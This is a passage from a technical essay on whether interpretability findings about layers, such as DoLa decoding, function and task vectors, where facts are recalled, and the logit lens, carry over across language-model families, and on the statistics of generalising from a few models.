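| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85 → 86 |
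| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82 → 82 |

Llama 1, the family on which Chuang and colleagues had developed the method, was the only one that clearly improved on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Pythia was the only other family that clearly improved on TruthfulQA, and it got worse on FACTOR. The method did almost nothing for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the gains did not carry over even to later Llama models from the same developer. The small changes deserve little weight, because the appendix gives a lower baseline for Qwen 2 7B that turns its loss on MC1 into a gain of about 0.02. The fall of 0.17 on MC2 in Qwen 2 72B is too large to dismiss in this way.

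Part of the original gain came from a scoring error. The score of an answer with several tokens is normally the sum of their log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so extra tokens can't raise it. Chuang and colleagues instead added up the raw scores from step 4 without converting them into probabilities. According to Da Silva and colleagues, these raw scores were all positive, so every extra token raised the total, which favored the longest answer. They reproduced the effect without contrasting any layers. They shifted the final layer's logits all above zero and then added a constant of 20, which raised Llama 1 7B from 0.41 to 0.62 on MC2, the same score they got from DoLa with the faulty scoring.

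A researcher who reused the original scoring in a retest would have repeated this error and concluded that DoLa works in most families. With that scoring, the appendix shows DoLa raising MC2 in eight of the ten models, including Mistral, where the score rose from 0.48 to 0.63. With correct scoring, Mistral's gain was 0.00.

Even the corrected gain in Llama 1 depends on α. With α at 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues used, the best MC1 score was 0.25, slightly below the baseline. The score reached 0.32 only when α was 0, which removes step 3.

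To find out why DoLa failed, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions across the layers. Both stayed low for much of the stack and then began to rise at the same layer. In the Washington example, the earlier layer would give Seattle and Olympia 0.0001 each. The ratios would then be 5,000 and 4,000, and Seattle would still lead by the same proportion as in the final layer, because the contrast removes a wrong answer only if an earlier layer already favoured it.

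They also measured how strongly each attention or feedforward block changes the residual stream. For a stream vector *r* and a block's output *h*, they defined

apathy = (1 + cosine similarity of *r* and *h*) × (length of *r* − length of *h*).

If *r* has length 100 and the block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, apathy is 95. If the block adds one of length 90, apathy is 10. A high value means the block changes the stream little. The layer at which apathy began to rise differed between models, and seemed to match the layer at which the answers became more probable.

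This explains well why a contrast with early layers should fail, but less well why it worked in Llama 1 and Pythia. Da Silva and colleagues describe the simultaneous rise as general among the models they plotted, and don't show that it is absent in the two that improved. They tested only multiple-choice tasks, because the free-answer version of TruthfulQA needs a grading model based on GPT-3 that OpenAI no longer offers. They therefore didn't retest the gains that Chuang and colleagues reported for free answers.

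### Function vectors

The other two methods concern in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model answers "small", although the prompt doesn't mention antonyms. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model's activations contain a compact representation of the task that they could move to another prompt.

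They built such a function vector in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that show ten examples of one task, and average the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: cold", from which it can't infer the task. Replace the output of one head with that head's average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
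3. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects.
4. For the task in question, add up the selected heads' averages from step 1.

If *f* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the effect of head *a* is

effect of *a* = *f*(shuffled prompt, *a* replaced by its average) − *f*(shuffled prompt),

and the function vector for task *t* is the sum of the selected averages, v_t = Σ ā_t. Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and up to 100 heads in larger models. To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed a zero-shot prompt, which contains a new question but no examples.

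The five models were GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. Averaged over six tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation into French, the vector raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The choice of heads mattered, since adding an average of the whole layer's activations to GPT-J achieved only 9.5%. The antonym vector also worked inside ordinary sentences. Given a phrase such as "When I think of the word", followed by the test word, GPT-J produced the antonym far more often with the vector than without it.

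Todd and colleagues also found that the selected heads in GPT-J were mostly in the early-middle layers. The vector worked best when they added it there, about a third of the way through the model, and its effect fell sharply in late layers. They saw this pattern across their models and tasks.

### Task vectors and the retest

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel et al., 2023) introduced task vectors, which are simpler than function vectors because researchers don't have to select attention heads. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with a few examples and copies the whole state at the last token after one layer. In a zero-shot prompt, the researcher then replaces the state at that layer with the copy, whereas a function vector is added to the existing state.

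Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 word-pair tasks, though the task-vector test left out a few models. They compared each model's zero-shot accuracy with each vector to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt (five-shot accuracy). They tried every layer and kept the best one. For function vectors, they ran one test close to the original settings and another with a wide search over the number of heads and the strength of the vector. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that reached a given fraction of five-shot accuracy.

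| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The 90% column exaggerates the drop from the original results. Todd and colleagues reported averages of 57.5% for GPT-J and 83.8% for Llama 2 70B, which would also fall below 90%, although they used a fixed layer and a somewhat different measure. The 50% column is better evidence of a failure to transfer. At default settings, more than half of the pairs recovered less than half of five-shot accuracy.

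But the scores after the search are probably somewhat too high, because the best score among many settings will be partly due to luck. For a 32-layer model, Da Silva and colleagues scored 2,048 settings (eight head counts, eight strengths and 32 layers), each on 50 word pairs per task.

The claim about layers also weakened. In some models, the vectors had no effect at any layer. In the others, the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across all layers, so a user who copied the layer from another model's results could easily miss the effect.

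The idea that a few heads carry the task also held in only some models. GPT-J came close to its best performance at naming capitals when the vector contained just 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral v0.3 7B got little from the vector until it contained 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and kept improving up to 512. In GPT-J, the same few heads mattered for most tasks, while in Llama 3.1 8B different tasks relied on different heads.

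Much of this variation is unrelated to the model family. Translating from English into another language worked badly in many models, while translating into English was easier. Versions trained further to follow instructions responded better to function vectors than their base models, on average, but worse to task vectors. The percentages in the table pool these differences. A figure of 52% could mean that about half of the models succeed on every task or that every model succeeds on about half of the tasks, and these would imply very different things about how far the results depend on the family. Other kinds of steering are also unreliable within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect varies between inputs and sometimes goes in the wrong direction, and that steering fails altogether for some behaviours.

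The retest is consistent with the original discovery that some models contain a compact, movable representation of a task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports task vectors even in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data, which suggests that many transformers can form them, though it calls the underlying mechanism "poorly understood". But even if most models contain such a representation, it may be too weak, or too spread out across layers, to steer them. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (June 2026) still described function vectors as tending to emerge in middle layers and as robust to changes in the prompt. That may be a fair summary of the tendency, but given the retest results, it is a poor basis for choosing a layer in a model that nobody has measured.

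### The search for a cause of the steering failures

Da Silva and colleagues considered three explanations for the differences between models. The first was that many developers now train in two stages, the second on higher-quality text at a much lower learning rate, and that this might cause the late, sudden rise in answer probabilities that keeps DoLa from working. They tested the idea on OLMo, the only model at the time whose developers had released suitable checkpoints. The pattern was much the same at the end of both stages, and was already present after the first 100 billion tokens of training. They didn't consider this a refutation, since it came from one model.

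Next they compared the models' architectures, including the numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary size, vector length, type of attention and activation function. None of these differences corresponded to success or failure. Only Gemma 2 9B stood out. Google had trained it by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Unlike with the other models, the logit lens gave its top token a probability of almost 1 in early layers, though such an extreme value may be due to the lens as much as to the model.

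They could only raise the third explanation, differences in training data, as a possibility. Their list of training details gives it some support. Of the ten models in the DoLa retest, the two that improved on TruthfulQA were trained on the least text, as far as published figures show. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 1 7B on about 1 trillion, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2 and more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. But OLMo showed the late rise after only 100 billion tokens, a third of Pythia's total. If that late rise is what makes DoLa fail, the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

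The researchers lacked the resources to train models that differ in only one respect, as a controlled experiment would require. They also note that newer models and other tasks might give different results.

### Where models recall facts

Steering can fail for reasons unrelated to where a model handles something, so its success is only an indirect measure of location. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) directly compared where different model families recall facts. By their account, earlier studies had examined only GPT-type models and had traced the recall of facts to feedforward blocks in early layers, at the last token of the subject (the last token of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in").

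Choe and colleagues examined 17 models: five GPT-type models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models, and four that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. They ran three tests on each model, using 100 factual sentences that the model completed correctly.

- In the restoration test, they added noise to the subject, so that the model tended to lose the fact. They then restored the clean output of the attention or feedforward block at one layer and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.
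- In the severing test, they restored the clean state but kept either the attention or the feedforward blocks at their noisy values, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared.
- In the knockout test, they used no noise. They set the output of five consecutive attention or feedforward blocks at the subject's last token to zero, and checked how many of the model's 50 most likely words still had to do with the subject.

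The table compares the first two tests for the four models that Choe and colleagues present as representative. For severing, they picked the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Early block that stood out in restoration | Recovery lost by severing attention | Recovery lost by severing feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Feedforward | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Feedforward | 11% | 89% |
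| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

Qwen differs from GPT and Llama in the restoration test, but all four depend mainly on feedforward blocks in the severing test. Choe and colleagues trust the restoration result because severing may understate the importance of attention blocks, since information can take other routes through them when one is cut off. The knockout test supports this view. Blocking early attention in the Qwen-based models substantially reduced the number of related words, as blocking early feedforward blocks did in GPT and Llama.

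That argument is plausible, but the knockout test changed several things at once. It blocked five layers together and counted words associated with the subject, whereas the other tests measured the probability of one correct answer. The evidence supports a larger role for early attention in Qwen more strongly than it supports attention replacing the feedforward blocks. In the additional restoration results for other model sizes, Choe and colleagues themselves describe Qwen models as using both.

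Models within the same family differed too. GPT-2 Large also showed a significant contribution from early attention. In the knockout test, Llama 3.2 3B behaved like Qwen, while Llama 3.1 8B behaved like GPT. A DeepSeek model based on Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results. Researchers whose only Llama model was Llama 3.2 3B could have wrongly concluded that the whole Llama family behaves like Qwen.

For fact recall, the DeepSeek models were better grouped by the model they were built from than by their shared developer and name. The one based on Llama recalled facts through early feedforward blocks, while those based on Qwen generally resembled Qwen. Further training on R1's outputs left the pattern mostly intact.

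Choe and colleagues also looked for the cause. Some names take several tokens, which the model has to combine through attention, so they repeated the restoration test with subjects of one token. The difference between families remained. They then compared design choices:

- Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have feedforward blocks of similar width (14,336 and 13,824) but different patterns of recall.
- Qwen2.5 1.5B has 336 attention heads in total and Qwen2.5 14B has 1,920, yet both rely on early attention.
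- Llama and Qwen use the same grouped form of attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, but their results differ.
- The vocabulary of Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's, while its pattern of recall is closer to GPT-2's.

No single factor explained the results. The comparisons show only that the results differ by model family. Families differ in data and training as well as architecture, so the comparisons don't establish that "architectural variations" caused the difference, which is the explanation given in the abstract.

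The layerwise part of the earlier finding held up better than the part about components. In every family, the strongest effects at the subject's last token were in early layers, but whether attention or feedforward blocks produced them varied by family. This matters for correcting facts by editing weights, because existing editing methods mostly target feedforward blocks. Choe and colleagues recommend targeting attention in Qwen models, but they didn't test whether such edits work better.

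### Which language the middle layers resemble

Researchers sometimes state the limits of their own layerwise findings. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether models trained mostly on English text use English internally when they work in other languages. They studied three sizes of Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese.

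The researchers gave the models tasks with one obvious answer, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese after four worked examples. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English translations. They could then use the logit lens to measure, at every layer, the probability of the Chinese word and of its English equivalent, "flower".

In layers 1 to 40 of the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, neither word had noticeable probability, and the distribution over the vocabulary was almost uniform. The English word was more likely in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word was more likely in the last ten. The two smaller models showed a similar pattern, and results for German, French and Russian were broadly consistent.

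Wendler and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Llama 2, most of each vector pointed in directions that have little influence on the next token, so the logit lens could not read them. They propose that these layers represent concepts, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to words of other languages because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, English biases the representation, but the model doesn't translate everything into English first.

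The amount of English in the training data may not be the only reason. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose as fast as that of the English one, or faster. In the other three languages, where many of the test words took several tokens, English came first. A language may therefore show up earlier when the model's vocabulary has whole tokens for its words, which would make the result depend on the tokenizer as well as the training text.

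Wendler and colleagues limited their claim to Llama 2 and reported initial evidence that Mistral-7B behaves the same way. Both models were trained mainly on English, so we can't tell from these results which language, if any, would dominate in a model trained largely on Chinese or Japanese. If the dominant language depends on its share of the training text, the middle layers of such a model should be closer to its main language. They suggested testing this on versions of Llama 2 that other developers had trained further on a different mix of languages. Unlike comparisons between families, this would vary the language while keeping the architecture and most of the training history the same.

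The choice of method makes it difficult to test more models. The logit lens fails on BLOOM, which is an obvious candidate because it is multilingual. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final prediction, so it would decode an English intermediate state as the Chinese answer and hide the effect they were looking for.

### Findings reported only in Claude

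Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers can test a layerwise finding from Claude only by looking for the same pattern in open-weight families. Until someone does this, a finding reported only in Claude, such as that of the "global workspace" paper of July 2026, is supported by evidence from only one family. If the pattern were missing from Qwen or Llama, outsiders would still not know whether Claude works differently or the original measurement was wrong. Da Silva and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations for DoLa because they were able to run Llama 1 themselves, and they found both a scoring error and a real difference between models.

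## What one contrary model proves

A single model that lacks a pattern can refute a layerwise finding, provided the finding is a claim about every model of some kind. Suppose the claim is that all models in a scope S show a pattern X. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. Model *m* is in S.
2. The measurement is valid for *m*, so it would show X if *m* had it.
3. The measurement does not show X in *m*.
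4. Therefore *m* lacks X, and the claim about all models in S is false.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so a defender of the claim must argue that *m* is out of scope, that the measurement fails in *m*, or that the result is a fluke.

One model *m* that lacks X shows only that X isn't universal. It doesn't show that X is rare, since 99 models out of 100 could still have it, or that *m* is typical, even of its own family. Researchers need a sample of models to estimate how common X is. The claim that some models show X is compatible with any number of models that don't. One contrary model also has little effect on an average. If 19 models peak at relative depth 0.5 and a twentieth peaks at 0.1, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

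How much one model can refute depends on the form of the claim. OLMo showed the late rise in answer probabilities before its second stage of training, but Da Silva and colleagues didn't count this as a refutation of their hypothesis. They were right if the hypothesis is that a second stage tends to produce the rise. If the hypothesis is that the rise never appears without a second stage, OLMo alone refutes it, as long as the logit lens is accurate for OLMo.

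### XLNet and ELECTRA compared with BERT

In 2019 Tenney and colleagues found that information about grammar was available in earlier layers of BERT than information about meaning, but they left open whether other models share this order. Most later probing studies still examined only BERT. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues compared BERT with two related 12-layer models, XLNet and ELECTRA. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, XLNet to predict the words of a sentence in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect which words another network had replaced.

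They used a description-length probe, which measures how much a layer's vectors help to compress a set of labels. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the correct labels to a receiver, when both already have the vectors. Without using the vectors, each label with *K* possible values costs log₂ *K* bits. With them, the sender can proceed in stages:

1. Send a small first portion of the labels at full cost.
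2. Train a classifier on that portion. The receiver can train the same one.
3. Use the classifier's predictions to encode the next portion. A label to which it gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so one predicted at 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat.

The total is small only if the classifier becomes accurate quickly, so the measure penalises a probe that needs a great deal of data to learn the task. For *N* labels, the score is

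compression = *N* log₂ *K* / total bits sent.

A compression score of 1 means the vectors don't help. The 207,830 coreference labels are yes or no, so they take one bit each to encode without the vectors. With the vectors from BERT's layer 9, they take about 45,400 bits in total, a compression score of 4.58.

The table gives each model's highest compression, with the layer where it occurs in brackets. Layer 0 is the input embeddings.

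| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 15.25 (8) | 14.13 (6) | 16.15 (8) |
| Named entities | 16.87 (9) | 15.46 (4) | 16.88 (6) |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 (7) | 13.32 (4) | 14.44 (7) |
| Coreference | 4.58 (9) | 3.97 (9) | 5.88 (10) |
| Relations between nouns | 3.04 (9) | 2.97 (10) | 3.37 (8) |

Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. Their scores support the claim about XLNet better than the one about ELECTRA. XLNet peaks two to five layers earlier than BERT on the first three tasks. On the last two, its curve is almost flat from the middle layers to its peak, so the peak layer means little. Its centre of gravity is 0.3 to 0.5 layers earlier than BERT's on dependencies, entities, semantic roles and coreference. These differences look small partly because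 compression is well above zero at every layer, which keeps all the centres near layer 6.

ELECTRA's centre of gravity is later than BERT's on coreference (6.8 against 6.5), about the same on semantic roles, and slightly earlier on entities. Its last layer retains more information than BERT's about dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, which fits the conclusion, but less about entities.

XLNet is therefore a counterexample to the assumption that models of this type hold linguistic information at the same depth, but not to the order that Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019. In XLNet, semantic roles peak at layer 4 and dependencies at layer 6, which reverses that order, and a researcher who had measured only XLNet might have concluded that the order was wrong. But with the same probe, semantic roles also peak before dependencies in BERT, at layers 7 and 8. The change in the probe,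 or in how its results were summarized, explains the reversal at least as well as the change of model does. Coreference still peaks after both tasks in all three models.

Whether a counterexample refutes a claim also depends on whether the claim is about every case or the average. Tenney and colleagues found single sentences that BERT processed out of the usual order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. Probes on later layers labelled it as an organisation, the sports team, but only after its semantic role had become clear. This sentence refutes the claim that BERT always settles entity types before semantic roles, but it doesn't refute Tenney and colleagues' claim, which was about the average order.

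### Measurements that fail in some families

XLNet already seemed to be a more extreme counterexample in 2020. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that year that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings for coreference. The evidence was the weights a probe learned to give each layer when combining them, a technique Tenney and colleagues had also used on BERT.

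The weights are comparable only if the vectors at different layers have similar lengths. They do in BERT, but in XLNet the embedding vectors are far shorter than those of any other layer. If one layer's vectors have length 2 and another's have length 20, the two contribute equally to the mix when their weights are 0.91 and 0.09. Someone who took these weights as a measure of information would conclude that nearly all of it was in the first layer. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest scaling all the vectors to a common length before mixing them, or probing each layer separately, as the description-length method does.

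The logit lens has a similar weakness. According to a review of interpretability methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it assumes that a middle layer's vector is already in the format that the output layer expects. Training doesn't force a model to meet this assumption, and some families don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that these models delay all prediction until the late layers.

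Belrose and colleagues also measured how far the lens favours certain words regardless of the text. They averaged its probabilities over many positions and compared them with the model's final probabilities, averaged in the same way. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, which is hundreds of times less.

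They traced the problem to two causes. Later layers may add vectors that are not zero on average, and the lens leaves this contribution out. The directions along which activations vary most also change with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned offset b for each layer:

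tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b).

For Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family, it is harder to tell whether the lens or the model is unusual. Distillation is only one possible reason for the near-certain top token that Da Silva and colleagues saw in its early layers, because Gemma 2 is unusual in other ways that affect a lens. According to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model normalises both the input and the output of every attention and feedforward block. It also caps its final logits:

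capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit / 30).

Gemma 2 caps its logits before computing probabilities. The logit lens as usually defined has no cap, so it can make the model look far more certain than its own output step would. For example, two tokens with raw logits of 60 and 30 would differ in probability by a factor of about 430 with the cap and about 10 trillion without it.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested how the cap affects a different measurement. It studies learned interventions on a model's activations, and one of its formulas predicts the largest effect such an intervention can have on new test cases. The formula's median error was 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1 to 5.6% in models without a cap. Removing the cap while leaving the weights, test cases and internal vectors unchanged eliminated most of Gemma 2's difference, though not all of it. Most of the deviation therefore arose in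 the final step, after the last layer, and would have been poor evidence that Gemma 2's layers work differently.

### Gemma-4 and the scope of a claim

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, defended a general claim by limiting its scope. They studied whether models know who is meant to act in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). They wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, and for each one measured three things:

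- *behaviour*, whether the model prefers the right name when asked;
- *readout*, whether the logit lens prefers the right name, at the best layer;
- *recoverability*, whether a linear probe can pick the right name, at the best layer.

They claim that, over all the sentences, recoverability is at least as high as readout, and readout is at least as high as behaviour. They interpret the surplus, which is recoverability minus behaviour, as information that a model contains but doesn't use.

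| Model | Behaviour | Recoverability | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.594 | 0.938 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.573 | 0.812 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.510 | 0.625 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.708 | 0.750 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.469 | 0.667 | 0.198 |

In the Gemma-4 base model, readout is also 0.604, so the lens and the probe do equally well and the surplus almost vanishes. Lu and colleagues call this model an architectural boundary, "not a counterexample". They argue that it differs from the others in its multimodal training, mixed types of attention, smaller effective size, and extra set of embeddings that feeds into every layer.

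The model is a counterexample to the claim that models contain substantially more than they use, but not to the weaker claim about ordering. Its three scores satisfy the ordering because the ordering allows ties. Only the stronger claim needs the boundary.

Narrowing a claim after a contrary result is legitimate when researchers base the new boundary on a property they can identify without looking at the result, and apply it to every model alike. The narrower claim should also lead to a new prediction. If the extra embeddings close the gap, other models with such embeddings should lack the gap too, and removing or altering the embeddings should bring it back. Researchers explained one exception this way by testing Gemma 2's logit cap. A boundary based on everything unusual about the deviating model predicts nothing, because no other model will share all of those properties.

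By these standards the case for the Gemma-4 boundary is weak, although Lu and colleagues present the model as an architectural contrast from the outset. Size can't explain the boundary, since smaller Qwen and Llama models show the gap clearly. The instruction-tuned Gemma-4 has the same architecture as the base model but a surplus of 0.198, larger than that of Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, which stays within the scope. Llama-3.2-3B Instruct also stays within the scope, although it has exactly the surplus that marks Gemma-4 as a boundary. Lu and colleagues point out this match, and leave open where the gap disappears in larger models. In their abstract, they also count Gemma-4 among the seven models that confirm the ordering, yet they decline to generalise to its architecture.

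The two surpluses of 0.042 have different origins. In Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, both behaviour and probe are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model uses most of what the probe can find. In the Gemma-4 base model, the probe gets only 29 of 48 sentences right, when guessing would average 24, so no large surplus could appear. The way the probe was trained may explain its low score. Lu and colleagues trained all their probes for a fixed 100 passes without normalising the inputs, so a probe could score low just because the model's activations have an unusual scale, much as XLNet's short embeddings distorted the layer weights. If that happened here, the Gemma-4 measurement is invalid, and the scope of the claim doesn't need to change.

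Lu and colleagues offer another reading that would weaken their interpretation. Gemma-4's extra embeddings may keep its middle layers in a format that the output matrix can read, which would make the logit lens more trustworthy there than in the Qwen and Llama models. The distance between lens and probe in those other models could then be due to the lens failing. They say their evidence doesn't separate the two readings, and they base their cross-family claims on Qwen3 and Llama-3.2.

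The models that agree with the claim need the same scrutiny. All eight German sentences of the "promised" type use one verb, so a probe could learn which verbs go with which answer. Lu and colleagues therefore tested their probes on verbs absent from the training data. For sentences of this type, only Qwen3-14B reached a high score and kept it on new verbs. In the six smaller models, the high scores depended on particular verbs, so part of their surplus may not reflect knowledge of the grammatical relation.

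### False counter-cases from searching many models

Suppose every model in the world shows X, but the measurement misses it 5% of the time, because the test items happened to be unfavourable. If a researcher tests 20 models and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false counter-case is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If 36 models are tested independently at the 5% significance level and none has a real effect, the probability that at least one still gives a significant result is 0.84. Someone who tests many models and then reports the one that stood out will therefore often be reporting noise.

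The 5% here is the chance that a test misses an effect that is there and so produces a false counter-case. The usual significance level instead limits how often a test finds an effect that isn't there. Researchers often plan for a miss rate of 20%. At that rate, if they count every non-significant result as a model without X, the probability of at least one false counter-case among 20 models is 0.99.

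A well-known neuroscience study shows how searches of this kind can produce false positives. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and an analysis that didn't correct for the number of locations tested found apparent brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has false positives too and should treat its findings as statistical and causal inferences. It adds that correcting for multiple comparisons, which was enough for the salmon, will not be enough for neural networks, where several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour.

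The correction still reduces one source of error in counter-cases, which is that a model can fail by chance. With 20 models, a miss rate of 0.25% per model keeps the probability of at least one chance failure at about 5%. Replication has the same effect, because a model that fails by chance on one set of items has only a 5% chance of failing again on a fresh set, and 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.25%. The second set has to be new, because running the same probe on the same sentences would reproduce the chance failure. Replication also can't detect a lens that gives wrong readings for a model family every time.

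Small test sets make the problem worse. Lu and colleagues checked their ordering separately in each language, which gave 21 combinations of model and language with 16 sentences each. The ordering failed in three. They reasonably did not treat these failures as refutations, because two were by no more than one sentence and the largest, Gemma-4 in German, was by a sentence and a half. The same caution applies to Gemma-4's overall result. With three random seeds and a single choice of layer, its probe averaged 0.569, below the readout of 0.604. This goes against the claimed ordering, but the difference is less than two sentences out of 48.

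### Control models, second methods and layer searches

A measurement that fails to find a pattern in a new model might be broken. Researchers can check this by running the same code on a control model already known to show the pattern, as Llama 1 was in the DoLa retest. BERT was the control for XLNet, and it also showed the reversed order of two tasks, so the reversal was not specific to XLNet.

A second method helps if it would fail for different reasons. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top guesses in early layers are mostly rare words with the logit lens but mostly common words with the tuned lens. It attributes the rare words to the logit lens's inability to read those layers. The tuned lens might have learned to favour common words during its own training, but the result remained when the study tested for that bias. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), switching from the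 logit lens to tuned lenses made no notable difference, though that check used one seed and only some of the layers. The tuned lens is a poor second method for testing claims that a middle layer differs from the output, because it learns to match the output.

Fayyaz and colleagues' second, better method for XLNet was to train classifiers on each layer's vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The most useful layers were shallow in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and deep in ELECTRA, and two further datasets gave consistent results. These results, the control model and the probe at every layer make XLNet's concentration of information in early layers a fairly solid counterexample. The main gap is that Fayyaz and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each model.

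Testing a claim that X happens somewhere in a model's layers requires a search across those layers. Lu and colleagues patched activations from other sentences into Qwen3-0.6B Instruct and counted how often this corrected a wrong answer. They then subtracted the correction rate for patches taken from sentences the model had also got wrong. On questions about "promised" sentences, the result was −0.05 at layer 20 and +0.37 at layer 26, while the probe had peaked at layer 16. Researchers who patched only at layer 20 would have reported no causal effect in this model. In the two base models they tested, the best layer for patching was at or close to the probe's peak, so choosing a layer based on those models would also have missed the effect.

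Searching every layer inflates the successes, but it makes a failure to find X more convincing, because X could have appeared at any of those layers. Da Silva and colleagues found that a steering vector had no effect at any layer in some models, which makes those models stronger counterexamples than if they had been tested at only one layer.

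## What three models show about the population of models

A pattern that appears in all three models of a study may still be absent from most other models. One model without the pattern would refute the claim that every model has it, but finding it in three models puts only wide limits on how common it is. These limits are easiest to calculate if the models are independent random draws from the population (all the models that the claim covers). Interpretability researchers don't choose their models this way, but the calculation still shows how little three models would establish even with ideal sampling.

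### Prevalence when every model agrees

Suppose pattern X has prevalence γ, meaning that a share γ of all models shows it. The probability that *n* randomly drawn models all show X is γⁿ. If half of all models show X, three randomly drawn models will all show it one time in eight.

To find a lower bound, look for the prevalence at which unbroken agreement would happen only 5% of the time:

γⁿ = 0.05, so lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*).

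For three models, the lower bound on prevalence is 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. If the prevalence were any lower, the chance of getting three out of three would be less than 5%, so the result is good evidence against those values but not against 40%. The best single estimate is still 100%, because it makes the observed result most likely.

A Bayesian calculation gives a somewhat higher bound. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the researcher believes before seeing any data. Under a uniform prior, every prevalence from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After three out of three models show X, the probability that the prevalence is below some value *g* is *g*⁴. Setting *g*⁴ to 0.05 gives a bound of 47%. Under the same updated distribution, the next model has a 4 in 5 chance of showing X. The bound is ten percentage points higher than the first method's because the prior puts half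 its weight on prevalences above 50%.

The table gives both bounds for samples of different sizes in which every model shows X. The last column gives the probability that a sample of that size would miss a variant found in 20% of models.

| Models, all showing X | 95% lower bound | Same, uniform prior | Chance of missing a 20% variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22% | 80% |
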